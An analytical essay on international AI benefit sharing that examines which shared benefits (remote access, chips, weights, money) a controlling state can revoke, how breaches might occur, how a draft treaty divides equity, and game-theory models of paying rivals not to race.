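# Sharing the benefits of AI among nations, and what can be done if the party in control breaks the agreement

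## The problem: promised benefits and a party that can withhold them

International AI benefit sharing means giving other countries part of the gains from advanced AI systems, such as use of the systems or a share of the money they earn. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note calls for it from both the UN's AI Advisory Body and the companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Every version of the idea is vulnerable because the systems sit in somebody's data centres, under some government's laws, and whoever holds them can stop sharing.

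In a hypothetical case, a US-led project builds the most capable AI in the world. Several other states have the money and engineers to attempt a rival, but they agree not to in return for cheap access to the project's systems and a fixed share of its profits. For three years everyone keeps to the terms. Hospitals, banks and ministries in the partner states come to depend on the project's AI, and the engineers who would have built a rival take other jobs or emigrate. The project then shuts off access and stops the payments, all within a week.

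The partners have refrained from building their own AI since they signed, but most of what they were promised in return was to come later. This difference in timing would matter less if they could quickly regain their original position, but after three years they can't, because the project is further ahead and their own teams have scattered.

### What the partners hold

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) can run the model without asking permission. The partners in the example have neither the project's weights nor enough compute. They have remote access, so they send requests over the internet to machines that the project controls, which run the model and send back the answers. The project is therefore the controlling party, meaning the state or project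 that physically holds the AI systems and can cut others off without their consent.

Remote access is one of the clearest examples of a revocable benefit, one that the giver can take back or switch off after granting it. Last year's profit share is much safer, as long as the partner holds it in its own treasury and not in an American bank. Next year's share has only been promised, so it can still be withheld.

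The harm a cut-off does to a partner depends on its outside option, meaning whatever it can fall back on if the agreement fails, such as another supplier or its own AI programme. Almost every country already has some outside option. Clare and colleagues point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, whose weights anyone can copy, hundreds of millions of times. But an open model is a good fallback only if it is not too far behind the project's systems, and a state that has stopped building its own AI systems cannot close that gap itself.

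Chinese chip purchases suggest how a state might try to preserve its outside option. According to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best AI chip that the American company Nvidia is licensed to sell there. He linked this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If that account is right, Chinese buyers, unlike the partners in the example, are accepting worse hardware now so that they depend less on an American licence later.

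American companies, rather than the US government, currently own the leading American models. A US promise to share these models would have to bind the companies as well as the government, and partners could lose access if either backed out.

### Benefits and power

Clare and colleagues, who are summarising a longer report by Claire Dennis and seven co-authors for the research organisation GovAI, define benefit sharing as efforts to "support and accelerate international access" to the economic or wider social benefits of AI. Markets spread a good deal of AI without such efforts, and the same summary lists redundancy as a risk, since a government might work hard to share what people were about to buy for themselves. Benefit sharing is therefore worth negotiating over only if it gives countries something the market would not. Similarly, a partner loses little from a breach if it only loses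 a discount on something it can still afford.

Power sharing means giving others something that changes the balance of power between giver and receiver, such as a copy of the model weights, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the project trains and uses its most advanced systems. States will ask for different things depending on what they give up. A country that never had a serious AI programme might sign for cheap access and some money, but one that abandons a serious programme is surrendering power and may want power in return.

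Benefits are hard to separate from power because one can be turned into the other. Money is the standard example of a benefit. But suppose the project pays a partner a sum equal to a tenth of the partner's national income every year, under an arrangement that the project cannot undo. The partner could spend that money on chips, engineers or missiles, and the payments would soon change what each side can do to the other.

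If the project can end the same payment at will, and the partner has built its budget around it, power shifts towards the project instead. Clare and colleagues similarly warn that some sharing arrangements could create dependencies which leading AI states then use to influence recipients. They add that a leading state with geopolitical aims may see this as a benefit. We can therefore conclude little from the size of a payment without also knowing who can take it away.

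### Three kinds of breach

A breach is a failure to do what the agreement requires. The breach in the example is obvious because access and payments stop. Others would be harder to notice. The project could keep the accounts open but slow them down, serve the partners an older model than the one it uses at home, or shift its earnings into a subsidiary so that a fixed share of "profits" comes to almost nothing. A partner would notice lost access the same day, but it might take months to notice a weaker model, and it cannot check the profits at all unless somebody lets it see the books.

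The project could also keep delivering but attach new conditions, such as requiring partners to adopt American safety rules, stop buying Chinese chips, or support the United States in some unrelated dispute. Conditions can be acceptable, and Clare and colleagues mention access in exchange for common governance standards as one reason a leading state might share at all. A condition becomes a breach when the project adds it after the partners have kept their side of the agreement and are in no position to refuse.

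This is probably the hardest breach to prove. The controlling party may have a genuine safety reason for its new condition, and outsiders who cannot inspect the systems will struggle to tell whether that reason is a pretext. Governments already argue about this. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 against letting safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology", and interprets the remark partly as criticism of US export controls on chips.

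The project could also seize joint assets. Suppose the partners had paid for half of a new data centre, built in the United States because the project's engineers are there. The project's guards stop admitting the partners' staff, and the project starts using the machines for its own work. The partners lose property as well as the benefits they expected, and the chips they paid for strengthen the project against them. A seizure may therefore leave them worse off than if they had never signed, whereas a failure to deliver leaves them worse off than they hoped to be.

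A remedy is anything the injured party can obtain or do after a breach, whether through a court, by its own action or through a mechanism the parties set up beforehand.

### Being able to break a promise, and being able to afford it

States can break nearly any treaty they sign, but they mostly don't, because they would lose something by doing so. We therefore learn little from knowing that the project can break its promise. Whether it can do so without losing anything depends on what its partners can still do.

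In the example, the other countries could restart their own programmes, preferably together. If one of them makes a component that the project's chips require, it could stop selling it. All of them could place less trust in future American promises on trade or defence. The project could still shut off access in an afternoon, but these possible responses would give it reasons not to.

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest, or because breaking it will be impossible. Those are two separate routes. A large deposit that the project forfeits on breach would work through its interests. Giving the partners their own copy of the weights would work through impossibility, as far as that model is concerned, since the project cannot make them forget a file. (It can train a better model and keep that one to itself.)

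AI makes it unusually hard to rely on a party's interests to keep it to an agreement. The project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way on all important matters and keep doing so. It would then not need the partners' components, trade or good opinion, and a penalty that deterred it when it signed might be trivial. Nobody knows whether AI will ever give anyone such a lead, and serious people disagree about it, but the partners have to decide whether to accept the bargain before they find out. If they think such a lead is reasonably likely, they may refuse a bargain that both sides would have liked and kept.

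### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

There is no binding treaty on sharing the benefits of AI. The US-China talks of 2026 are the most prominent diplomacy on advanced AI, and the two governments have published material from them only about communication and risk.

The talks began in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Roytburg, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. That same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. President Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The outcomes listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) include a standing AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for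 communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's wording, which is nearly identical but uses Trump's term for the technology, "super intelligence".

In both texts, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which does not commit anyone to share the benefits. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

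Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, were a little higher. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official account had a single line on the AI talks, about coordination, security risks and keeping AI under human control. Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit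 in Miami, where the unfinished business AsiaOne lists concerns tariffs.

A US government action that same week bears more directly on the invented case. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. "The remote access has been curtailed," Bessent said. This shows a government cutting off remote use of machines, including machines outside its own territory, while preparing for a friendly summit with the country affected, although it breached no sharing agreement because none existed.

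In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes China's pitch to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. This pitch is closer to benefit sharing than anything in the US-China texts, but it doesn't oblige China to deliver, and China too would be a controlling party for any system it ran on its own machines.

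### What the evidence can show

Nobody has signed an agreement like the one in the example, so every claim about what would follow a breach is an inference. Some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

Policy analyses, such as that of Clare and colleagues, can describe what states might share and what the obvious hazards are, but they are less useful for predicting what a government would choose. A formal model can show exactly when sharing or racing benefits a state, given the model's assumptions, but a reader who rejects those assumptions has no reason to accept the result.

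Earlier benefit-sharing agreements provide evidence of whether promised money and technology tend to arrive. Such evidence of actual behaviour is rare in this subject, but these agreements concerned other goods, and in most cases withholding them would not have made anyone overwhelmingly powerful. International law can establish what an injured state may claim and how it may lawfully retaliate, but a valid claim does not guarantee payment. History is the best evidence of what recipients manage to do when a supplier cuts them off, though the cases are few and each had its own causes.

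Commitment theory, the study of how parties make promises believable, can explain why a device should help and when it should stop helping, but not how much it would help. Draft treaties and technical designs can show that the clause can be written or the lock designed. Only a determined attempt to break the lock could show whether it would hold against the government of the country where the machines are located.

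## What could be shared, by what rule, and how easily it can be taken back

In the example, the project promised its partners cheap access and a share of its profits. It could instead have promised chips, training for their engineers, or a copy of the model, and some of these would have left the partners much better off on the day of the breach. In their full GovAI report, Clare and colleagues group the options into three routes: sharing the resources used to build AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn.

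They assess each route by what it would do for growth, self-reliance and cooperation between states. Partners who fear a breach also need to know whether the giver can take the benefit back. The three routes are a poor guide to that, because each includes something the giver could withdraw within a day and something it could never recover.

### Chips, engineers and data

Building AI takes computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Computing power is especially hard to get, because several steps in making advanced chips each depend on a single company. Governments could jointly pay for a pool of computers and share out time on them, much as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. They could also subsidise chips or cloud computing, which means renting computers in a data centre over the internet.

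Clare and colleagues see an advantage in cloud computing because a donor can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needs change. For a recipient worried about breach, that flexibility is a drawback, since the donor could cut off access during a dispute. Chips in the recipient's own data centre would keep running, but they would age, and replacements would have to come from the same few companies.

A country needs steady electricity, suitable buildings and capable engineers to use donated chips. Many countries lack even the basics. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Training more engineers would help, but graduates can leave. Clare and colleagues cite one set of 2022 figures in which only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A programme that trains people without creating jobs for them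 may therefore supply engineers to countries that are already ahead.

Nobody can take back what an engineer has learned, or a dataset once the recipient has its own copy. Nobody could take back published training methods either, but companies rarely publish enough for anyone else to repeat a training run.

The main security risk of sharing resources is that the recipient, or someone who steals from it, uses them to train a dangerous model. Cloud companies can reduce this risk by checking what kind of work their customers are running. Designers might also build controls into future chips, though Clare and colleagues think this needs a lot more research. Recipients should check whether a chip's maker can disable it from abroad, since access to such a chip can be revoked about as easily as access to a rented one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends "controlled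 cross-border flows" of compute, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries, though much depends on who would control them.

### Access to finished systems

Most people who use AI do not want to build it. They need an application, such as a chatbot, or remote access to a model for their own software. A country needs internet connections, devices, people who know how to use the answers, and some money to benefit from either. At January 2025 prices, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription would have cost at least a fifth of an average income in a low-income country.

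The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen a long way, but governments and companies could still make access cheaper. A company might charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could lend foreign buyers the money. The US export credit agency already does this, but Clare and colleagues put its AI financing at under $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023, which is very little given that the US wants the world to use its technology.

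Language also limits the benefits of sharing AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which presents work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports large gaps in performance in many underrepresented languages. Users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. But the brief also reports that applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits.

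The main security risk of access is misuse, for example to plan cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. With remote access, the provider can watch for this and refuse requests or close accounts. It cannot do so with open weights, because the model runs on other people's machines. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that nobody can contain such models after release and that users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. The same lack of control that creates this security risk also helps protect a partner that fears being cut off.

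*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible AI project run by the United States and its allies. The project could give users remote access from its own machines, or it could transfer the model to a licensed company in each participating state to serve local users. Inspectors would have to check that the company did not copy the model or retrain it to do dangerous things. If the project later cancelled a licence, the weights would still be in another state's jurisdiction. The project would need that state's help to get them back, and might not get it in a serious dispute.

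### Degrees of access

A project that offers remote access can decide how much access to give. It can share a model one to three generations older than its best, or a narrow model, such as one that reads medical scans, instead of a general one. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and filter its answers. It can monitor use in real time, audit it occasionally, or barely check it. It can slow the model down, limit how many copies a partner runs at once, or lend compute that partners may use only to run existing models.

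These choices let a nervous government share something when it would otherwise share nothing, but they can also make the promised access much less useful. If a tax ministry runs a thousand copies of a model and the project cuts the limit to a hundred, the ministry still has access, but a job that took a day now takes ten. If the agreement promised only "access", the ministry would have no grounds for complaint. The agreement would need to state a maximum age for the model, a minimum speed and a minimum number of copies, and say who may change these limits.

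*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, defines benefit sharing as a fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also sets out what countries must have in place before they are ready to benefit. The framework makes safety part of the definition, so a recipient takes on duties from the start, whereas GovAI's report treats security mostly as an obstacle that sharing has to overcome.

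That seems a more honest account of what leading states will demand. It also gives the controlling party a respectable reason to withhold things, and it favours remote access over open weights, because the provider can supervise remote access. The framework does not remove the conflict between safety and security of supply, and I doubt any framework could.

*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposals for the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, suggests a practical compromise. It recommends a public infrastructure of efficient baseline models, datasets in many languages, and free computing time for developers in partner countries. ("Global Majority" refers roughly to developing countries.) The baseline models would be open, so nobody could recall them, but they would presumably be too weak to cause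 much concern. The paper also suggests patent pools, in which the owners of several patents license them together, and a review of AI's benefits and harms led by developing countries. The review might also give recipients their own evidence for judging whether a safety restriction was a pretext. None of this would compensate a state for abandoning a serious AI programme, since it could probably have built better models itself.

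### Money

Recipients need less in place to benefit from money than from chips or chatbots. For example, a village without an internet connection can still use a clinic paid for with AI profits. But the country still needs a trustworthy way to receive and spend the money. Clare and colleagues leave open whether it should go to governments, which might misuse it, or directly to individuals, which would involve outsiders handing out large sums inside another country.

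One proposal, the Windfall Clause, put forward by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors in 2019, would have AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Signing costs a company little, because such profits look unlikely at the time. If they arrive, the company will owe a very large sum, and its shareholders will want to know whether the promise is binding. OpenAI began with a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the excess to a non-profit. By early 2025, it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investment, as Clare and colleagues note.

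Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, but few of them can tax much of the industry. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that the chips and the leading companies are concentrated in a handful of rich countries, which can set the tax rates, while other countries rent chips from them. Any money to be shared internationally would therefore start out in the treasuries of those few rich countries.

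A global AI fund could collect money from leading companies and governments and give it out as grants. Clare and colleagues think this might look more legitimate than a patchwork of national programmes. They also describe an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. The body's income would rise with the companies' profits, and so probably with the disruption AI causes.

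Existing institutions are working on a more modest scale. In a submission to a UN consultation, CCG and GNI (2026) ask for dedicated UN money for AI skills and institutions. They point to the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) mix of core budgets, cost-sharing and pooled funds. UNDP and the African Development Bank are partners in the AI 10 Billion Initiative, launched in Nairobi in February 2026. UNDP officials visited the bank in October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the UN climate talks, calls access to finance, data, computing capacity and skills essential if all countries are to use AI for climate action, but says its objectives "create no new obligations". None of these would give a country a legal claim to part of an AI project's profits.

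Countries could be given shares in AI companies. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* contrasts redistribution, which moves money after some people have become rich, with predistribution, which gives people income-producing assets beforehand. A country that owned shares before AI became very profitable would not have to ask others to share the profits later. It would still depend on the company to pay dividends and on the company's home government not to freeze foreign holdings. As with cash, the main security risk is that the recipient can spend the money on a rival AI programme or on weapons.

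### What the giver can take back

The table separates benefits that the three routes group together. The entries on how easily each benefit can be taken back assume that the giver is willing to break its promise but not to invade.

| Benefit | What the country needs first | Main security risk | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources:** rented computing time | Internet connection, engineers, data | Training dangerous models | Yes, at once |
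| **Resources:** chips on the recipient's soil | Steady electricity, a data centre, engineers | Training dangerous models; theft or resale | No, unless the chips have remote controls; the giver can refuse replacements |
| **Resources:** skills, data and methods | Schools, compute, and jobs that keep graduates at home | Wider ability to build dangerous systems | No, though skilled people may emigrate |
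| **Access:** applications and remote access | Internet connection, devices, basic skills, a usable language | Misuse, which the provider can monitor | Yes, at once |
| **Access:** a model run by a licensed local company | A data centre, electricity, engineers | Copying, theft or removal of safeguards | Only with the host government's help; the giver can stop updates |
| **Access:** open weights | Compute and engineers | Misuse that nobody can monitor or stop | No, but the giver can keep later models to itself |
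| **Money:** cash already paid | Institutions that can spend it well | Spending on rival AI or weapons | No, unless it sits in the giver's banks |
| **Money:** shares and future payments | A legal claim and a body to receive the money | Spending on rival AI or weapons | Yes, by withholding payment or freezing the shares |
| **Money:** a global fund | Agreed rules and a trusted manager | Depends on what the fund pays for | Future contributions, yes; money already in the fund, only if the giver controls it |

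Benefits that a provider can't take back tend to lose value or run out. Chips wear out, models fall behind and governments spend their cash. Remote access to an up-to-date model stays valuable because the provider keeps improving the model, which also keeps the recipient dependent. A recipient that wants both lasting value and protection against being cut off would have to ask for a mixture, such as a copy of this year's model and access to next year's.

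*Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7, describes access to AI as "fragile and reversible". It proposes binding access rights and continuity clauses to reduce a country's exposure when supply is interrupted. These would make a breach easier to recognise, but a continuity clause would still depend on the party that controls the machines keeping its promise.

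### Who gets how much

Even if the giver keeps its word, the recipients still have to divide what it gives them. Clare and colleagues leave open which rule they should use.

Equal shares per country are simple and treat states as legal equals, but they give each person in a small country far more than each person in a large one. Shares by population treat people equally but give larger states more. A rule based on need would send more to poor countries, though governments would argue about how to measure need, and a country's share would shrink as it prospered. A rule based on contribution would reward those who supplied money, chips or data. It could also reward a state for giving up its own AI programme, but nobody knows how to value a programme that was never built. Leading states may prefer to reward loyalty. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that a scheme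 designed around American interests could reinforce American dominance without giving developing countries much capacity of their own.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. Because this claim belongs to individuals, it fits poorly with giving each country an equal share. One of their five arguments, based on human rights, supports sharing according to need, but they accept that it seems to lose its force once people's basic needs are met.

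The philosopher William MacAskill's draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), contains an unusually specific rule for sharing ownership. The treaty would set up a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founding members would together hold 15%. Other countries and companies could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would belong to all countries in good standing, half of it split equally between countries and half by population.

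So 90% of the equity follows contribution, because the owners invest in proportion to what they hold. Need plays no part at all.

If the project distributes $1 trillion in profit among 190 countries with 8 billion people in total, the reserved 10% is $100 billion. Half of that, $50 billion, is split equally among the countries, so each gets about $263 million. The other $50 billion is split by population, which gives $6.25 per person. A country of 230 million people, about the population of Nigeria, would get $263 million plus $1.44 billion. A country of 400,000, about the population of Iceland, would get $263 million plus $2.5 million.

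| How to split the $100 billion | 230 million people: total | Per head | 400,000 people: total | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally per country | $526 million | $2.29 | $526 million | $1,316 |
| Half and half, as in the draft | $1.70 billion | $7.39 | $266 million | $664 |
| By population | $2.88 billion | $12.50 | $5 million | $12.50 |

Under the draft's rule, Nigeria receives over six times as much money as Iceland, but Iceland receives about 90 times as much per person. Iceland is also far richer than Nigeria. Any country with fewer than about 42 million people, the average in this calculation, does better under the draft than under a pure population rule. There are many such countries, and each can offer its signature, so there may be a good diplomatic reason to divide half the money equally among countries, though it is hard to think of a moral one.

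The American stake would meanwhile earn a return of $520 billion, or roughly $1,500 per American. In a large poor country, $7.39 per person would help only a little. The sums would be transformative only if the project's profits were many times larger.

The reserved share is also revocable. To stay in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train models using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without permission, and must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The members decide who qualifies by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could block any decision, although it could not reach two-thirds alone. A country that loses its standing loses its profits, its access to the project's models and all AI-related trade together. Even the 10% is provisional, since the treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years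 of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. (His wider proposal, though not the treaty text, also gives the other founding members technical means of restraining the United States.)

### Would the benefits spread anyway?

Clare and colleagues warn that this negotiation might be unnecessary, because prices are falling and people can already download good models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise argues that open weights let people in developing regions study and adapt advanced AI, and that they spread influence over it beyond a few companies.

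Evidence from late 2026 gives the objection some force. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same scores. On 3 December the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best one trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price.

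A partner with cheap access to a closed model should therefore judge the value of that access by comparing the model with the open model it could run instead. If the project shares only older models, the access may add almost nothing.

The gap is wider than these averages in some fields. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measures a longer lag in the skills needed to attack and defend computer systems. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and a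 controlling party would have those models too.

How much a lag of several months matters depends on the use. A hospital can wait that long, but a ministry defending its networks against an attacker with the newest model may not be able to. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". If AI progress speeds up, the same lag will also mean a larger difference in ability.

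Free model weights are also useless without machines to run them. Among 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey, the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of computing and infrastructure, named by 27%. Mozilla also found that the best model that can run on a single server scores ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people have no internet access. Even where open models work well, they spread the use of AI but not its ownership, so profits and tax revenue still go mostly to the countries that host the companies and data centres.

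Finally, a country that relies on new open-weight models has no agreement with anyone to keep releasing them. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. No government can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, but companies could stop publishing new models for commercial reasons, or because the Chinese or US government told them to. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it.

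## Sharing with all nations and sharing to satisfy rivals

The government with the best AI might share it with Malawi because many people there are poor, and with China because China could otherwise build a rival AI. One treaty could cover both countries. But if that government later no longer wanted to honor the treaty, it could stop supplying Malawi at little risk to itself, while cutting off China might restart an AI race.

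### Why a leading state would share

In the full GovAI report on benefit sharing, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues identify three motives for sharing. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and 590 million still will in 2030 if the current trend continues. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. The third is the leading states' own interest, which covers several different aims.

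A leading state might share so that others accept its safety rules, or to gain allies and customers. It might share defensive systems because a cyberattack or an epidemic abroad could spread to it, much as the United States already gives other governments, including China's, tracking data to prevent satellite collisions. It might also share so that other states lose less by coming second and are less inclined to race. Sharing to satisfy rivals falls under this last motive. A state receives benefits because it could otherwise race, steal, sabotage or attack.

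In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) develops this self-interested case. For example, the United States could give a competitor narrow AI systems useful mainly for defence. In return, the competitor would stop certain high-risk development and not steal American model weights. Justen's precedent is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States gained stronger allies and markets by helping Western Europe recover after the Second World War.

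### Two bargains compared

| | Sharing with all nations | Sharing to satisfy rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Who receives** | Every country, or every poor one | States that could race, steal, sabotage or attack |
| **What fixes the amount** | Need, population, or equality between states | How much harm the recipient could do |
| **What the giver wants in return** | Little or nothing, or compliance with safety rules | An end to the rival's most advanced AI work, and no theft or attacks |
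| **When it ends** | When the need ends, or never | When the threat fades |
| **What the recipient can do if it stops** | Protest, or look for another supplier | Resume racing, or do whatever else it had agreed not to do |

The countries with the strongest claim to help on grounds of fairness have the least recourse if they do not receive it. If AI puts many Malawians out of work, for example, Malawi will have a stronger claim to help but no more power to insist on it. It can complain at the United Nations and look for another supplier, but it cannot credibly threaten to build a frontier model.

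A rival is better placed, but only while it keeps up with the leader. As the leader pulls ahead, the rival can do less harm, and the leader would give up less to prevent that harm.

Some countries fall between the two because they can hurt a leader that breaks its promises even if they don't build a competing model. The Netherlands could not easily win an AI race, but a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. India has little frontier AI of its own but is an enormous market, and Tech Policy Press suggests that it could use that market to demand access on its own terms.

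A bargain that satisfies the United States and China could leave poor countries worse off. Both powers now have an incentive to offer technology to countries whose political support they want. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025) argues that this incentive could weaken if an agreement durably lowered tensions between them. It also argues that such an agreement would be hard to reach and harder to sustain, so this may not happen soon.

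### Proposals that do both

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought gives both motives for sharing. Countries outside the project would get money, access and a promise that its members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill wants these countries to benefit so that they have less reason to steal model weights, spy, race or take dangerous risks. He adds, in brackets, that sharing is also fairer and would improve people's lives.

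The terms reflect both motives. The formula for dividing the reserved 10% of equity does not depend on how dangerous a country is, but to stay in good standing a country must refrain from aggression and large unauthorised training runs. This is a real concession for China, whereas Malawi would be promising not to do something it cannot do anyway, so paying Malawi would gain the members very little. If the members later wanted to save money, cutting Malawi's share would be much less risky than cutting China's.

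Bargaining power also determines which countries are founding members. The eight founders other than the United States either belong to its closest intelligence-sharing alliance or supply something essential for making chips. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks a broader one may not be feasible. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and has a good claim to be included, but it is left out of the founding group as a concession to a rival, to make China more likely to join.

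### When cash stops being worth paying

Suppose a leader promises a rival $50 billion a year for as long as the rival stays out of the race. The leader values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.95. Paying forever would therefore cost the leader $50 billion ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $1 trillion in today's money. If the rival resumed the race and won, the leader would lose $20 trillion.

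The payments cost the leader $1 trillion. Keeping the promise is worthwhile while the rival's chance of winning is at least 5%, because 5% of $20 trillion is $1 trillion. If the chance falls to 1%, the threat is worth only $200 billion, and the leader does better to stop paying.

A shrewder leader would pay for somewhat longer. Suppose the rival's chance starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point each year it does no research. Another year's payment costs $50 billion, and removing a point of risk is worth $200 billion, so the leader should keep paying until the rival's chance reaches zero. That takes ten payments, with a present value of about $400 billion, after which the leader can safely stop.

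The rival can make the same calculation. If its AI programme is worth $600 billion to it, it would give that up for $1 trillion, but it will refuse a deal it expects to yield $400 billion. Both sides then lose a deal they would have preferred to a race, although the leader may have been sincere when it made the offer. Paying the trillion in advance would not help, because the rival could keep the money and race anyway.

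### Paying with knowledge instead

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that avoids this problem. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them for weapons work. The paper is a preliminary draft, and GovAI's page for it lists no later version.

The model is a race between two states. Each has a stock of "basic AI" knowledge, measured in discoveries, and the leader has a few more than the laggard. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states. Whichever state is ahead then chooses how much of its knowledge to give the other, from none to all. The laggard can use this knowledge without risking an accident, because the leader has already tested it.

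When only the leader has made a discovery, it gets the full benefit in each later period until the other state has it too. The two then split the benefit equally. Transformative AI (TAI) is an unknown distance ahead. Stafford and Trager define it loosely as a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Once one state reaches TAI, it gains something in every later period, the other state loses something in every later period, and neither has any more moves to make.

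If neither state's choices depend on what the other did earlier, they race. If their choices can depend on it, they can also reach a deal in which the laggard does no research and the leader hands over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, TAI, to itself. If either state breaks the deal even once, both return to racing and never cooperate again, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

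Under the deal, the laggard gets a steady supply of useful knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach TAI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

If the leader shares cash, the gap between it and the laggard can widen until the laggard is no longer a threat. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the gap constant, so the laggard could resume the race from about the same position after twenty periods as after one, and the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

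Stafford and Trager checked this by adding cash payments to the model. They found that sharing knowledge could sustain a deal when cash could not if basic discoveries came quickly but TAI was a long way off. When discoveries come quickly, the laggard can predict roughly when the gap will become so wide that the payments stop, and it wants to resume racing before then. The leader expects this and would stop paying earlier, which gives the laggard a reason to leave even sooner. Both sides can follow this reasoning back to the start, so they never make the deal.

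Both kinds of deal worked under some assumptions and only cash worked under others, so cash is not always worse. For example, if discoveries are rare, a laggard may accept cash because it expects the payments to last a long time.

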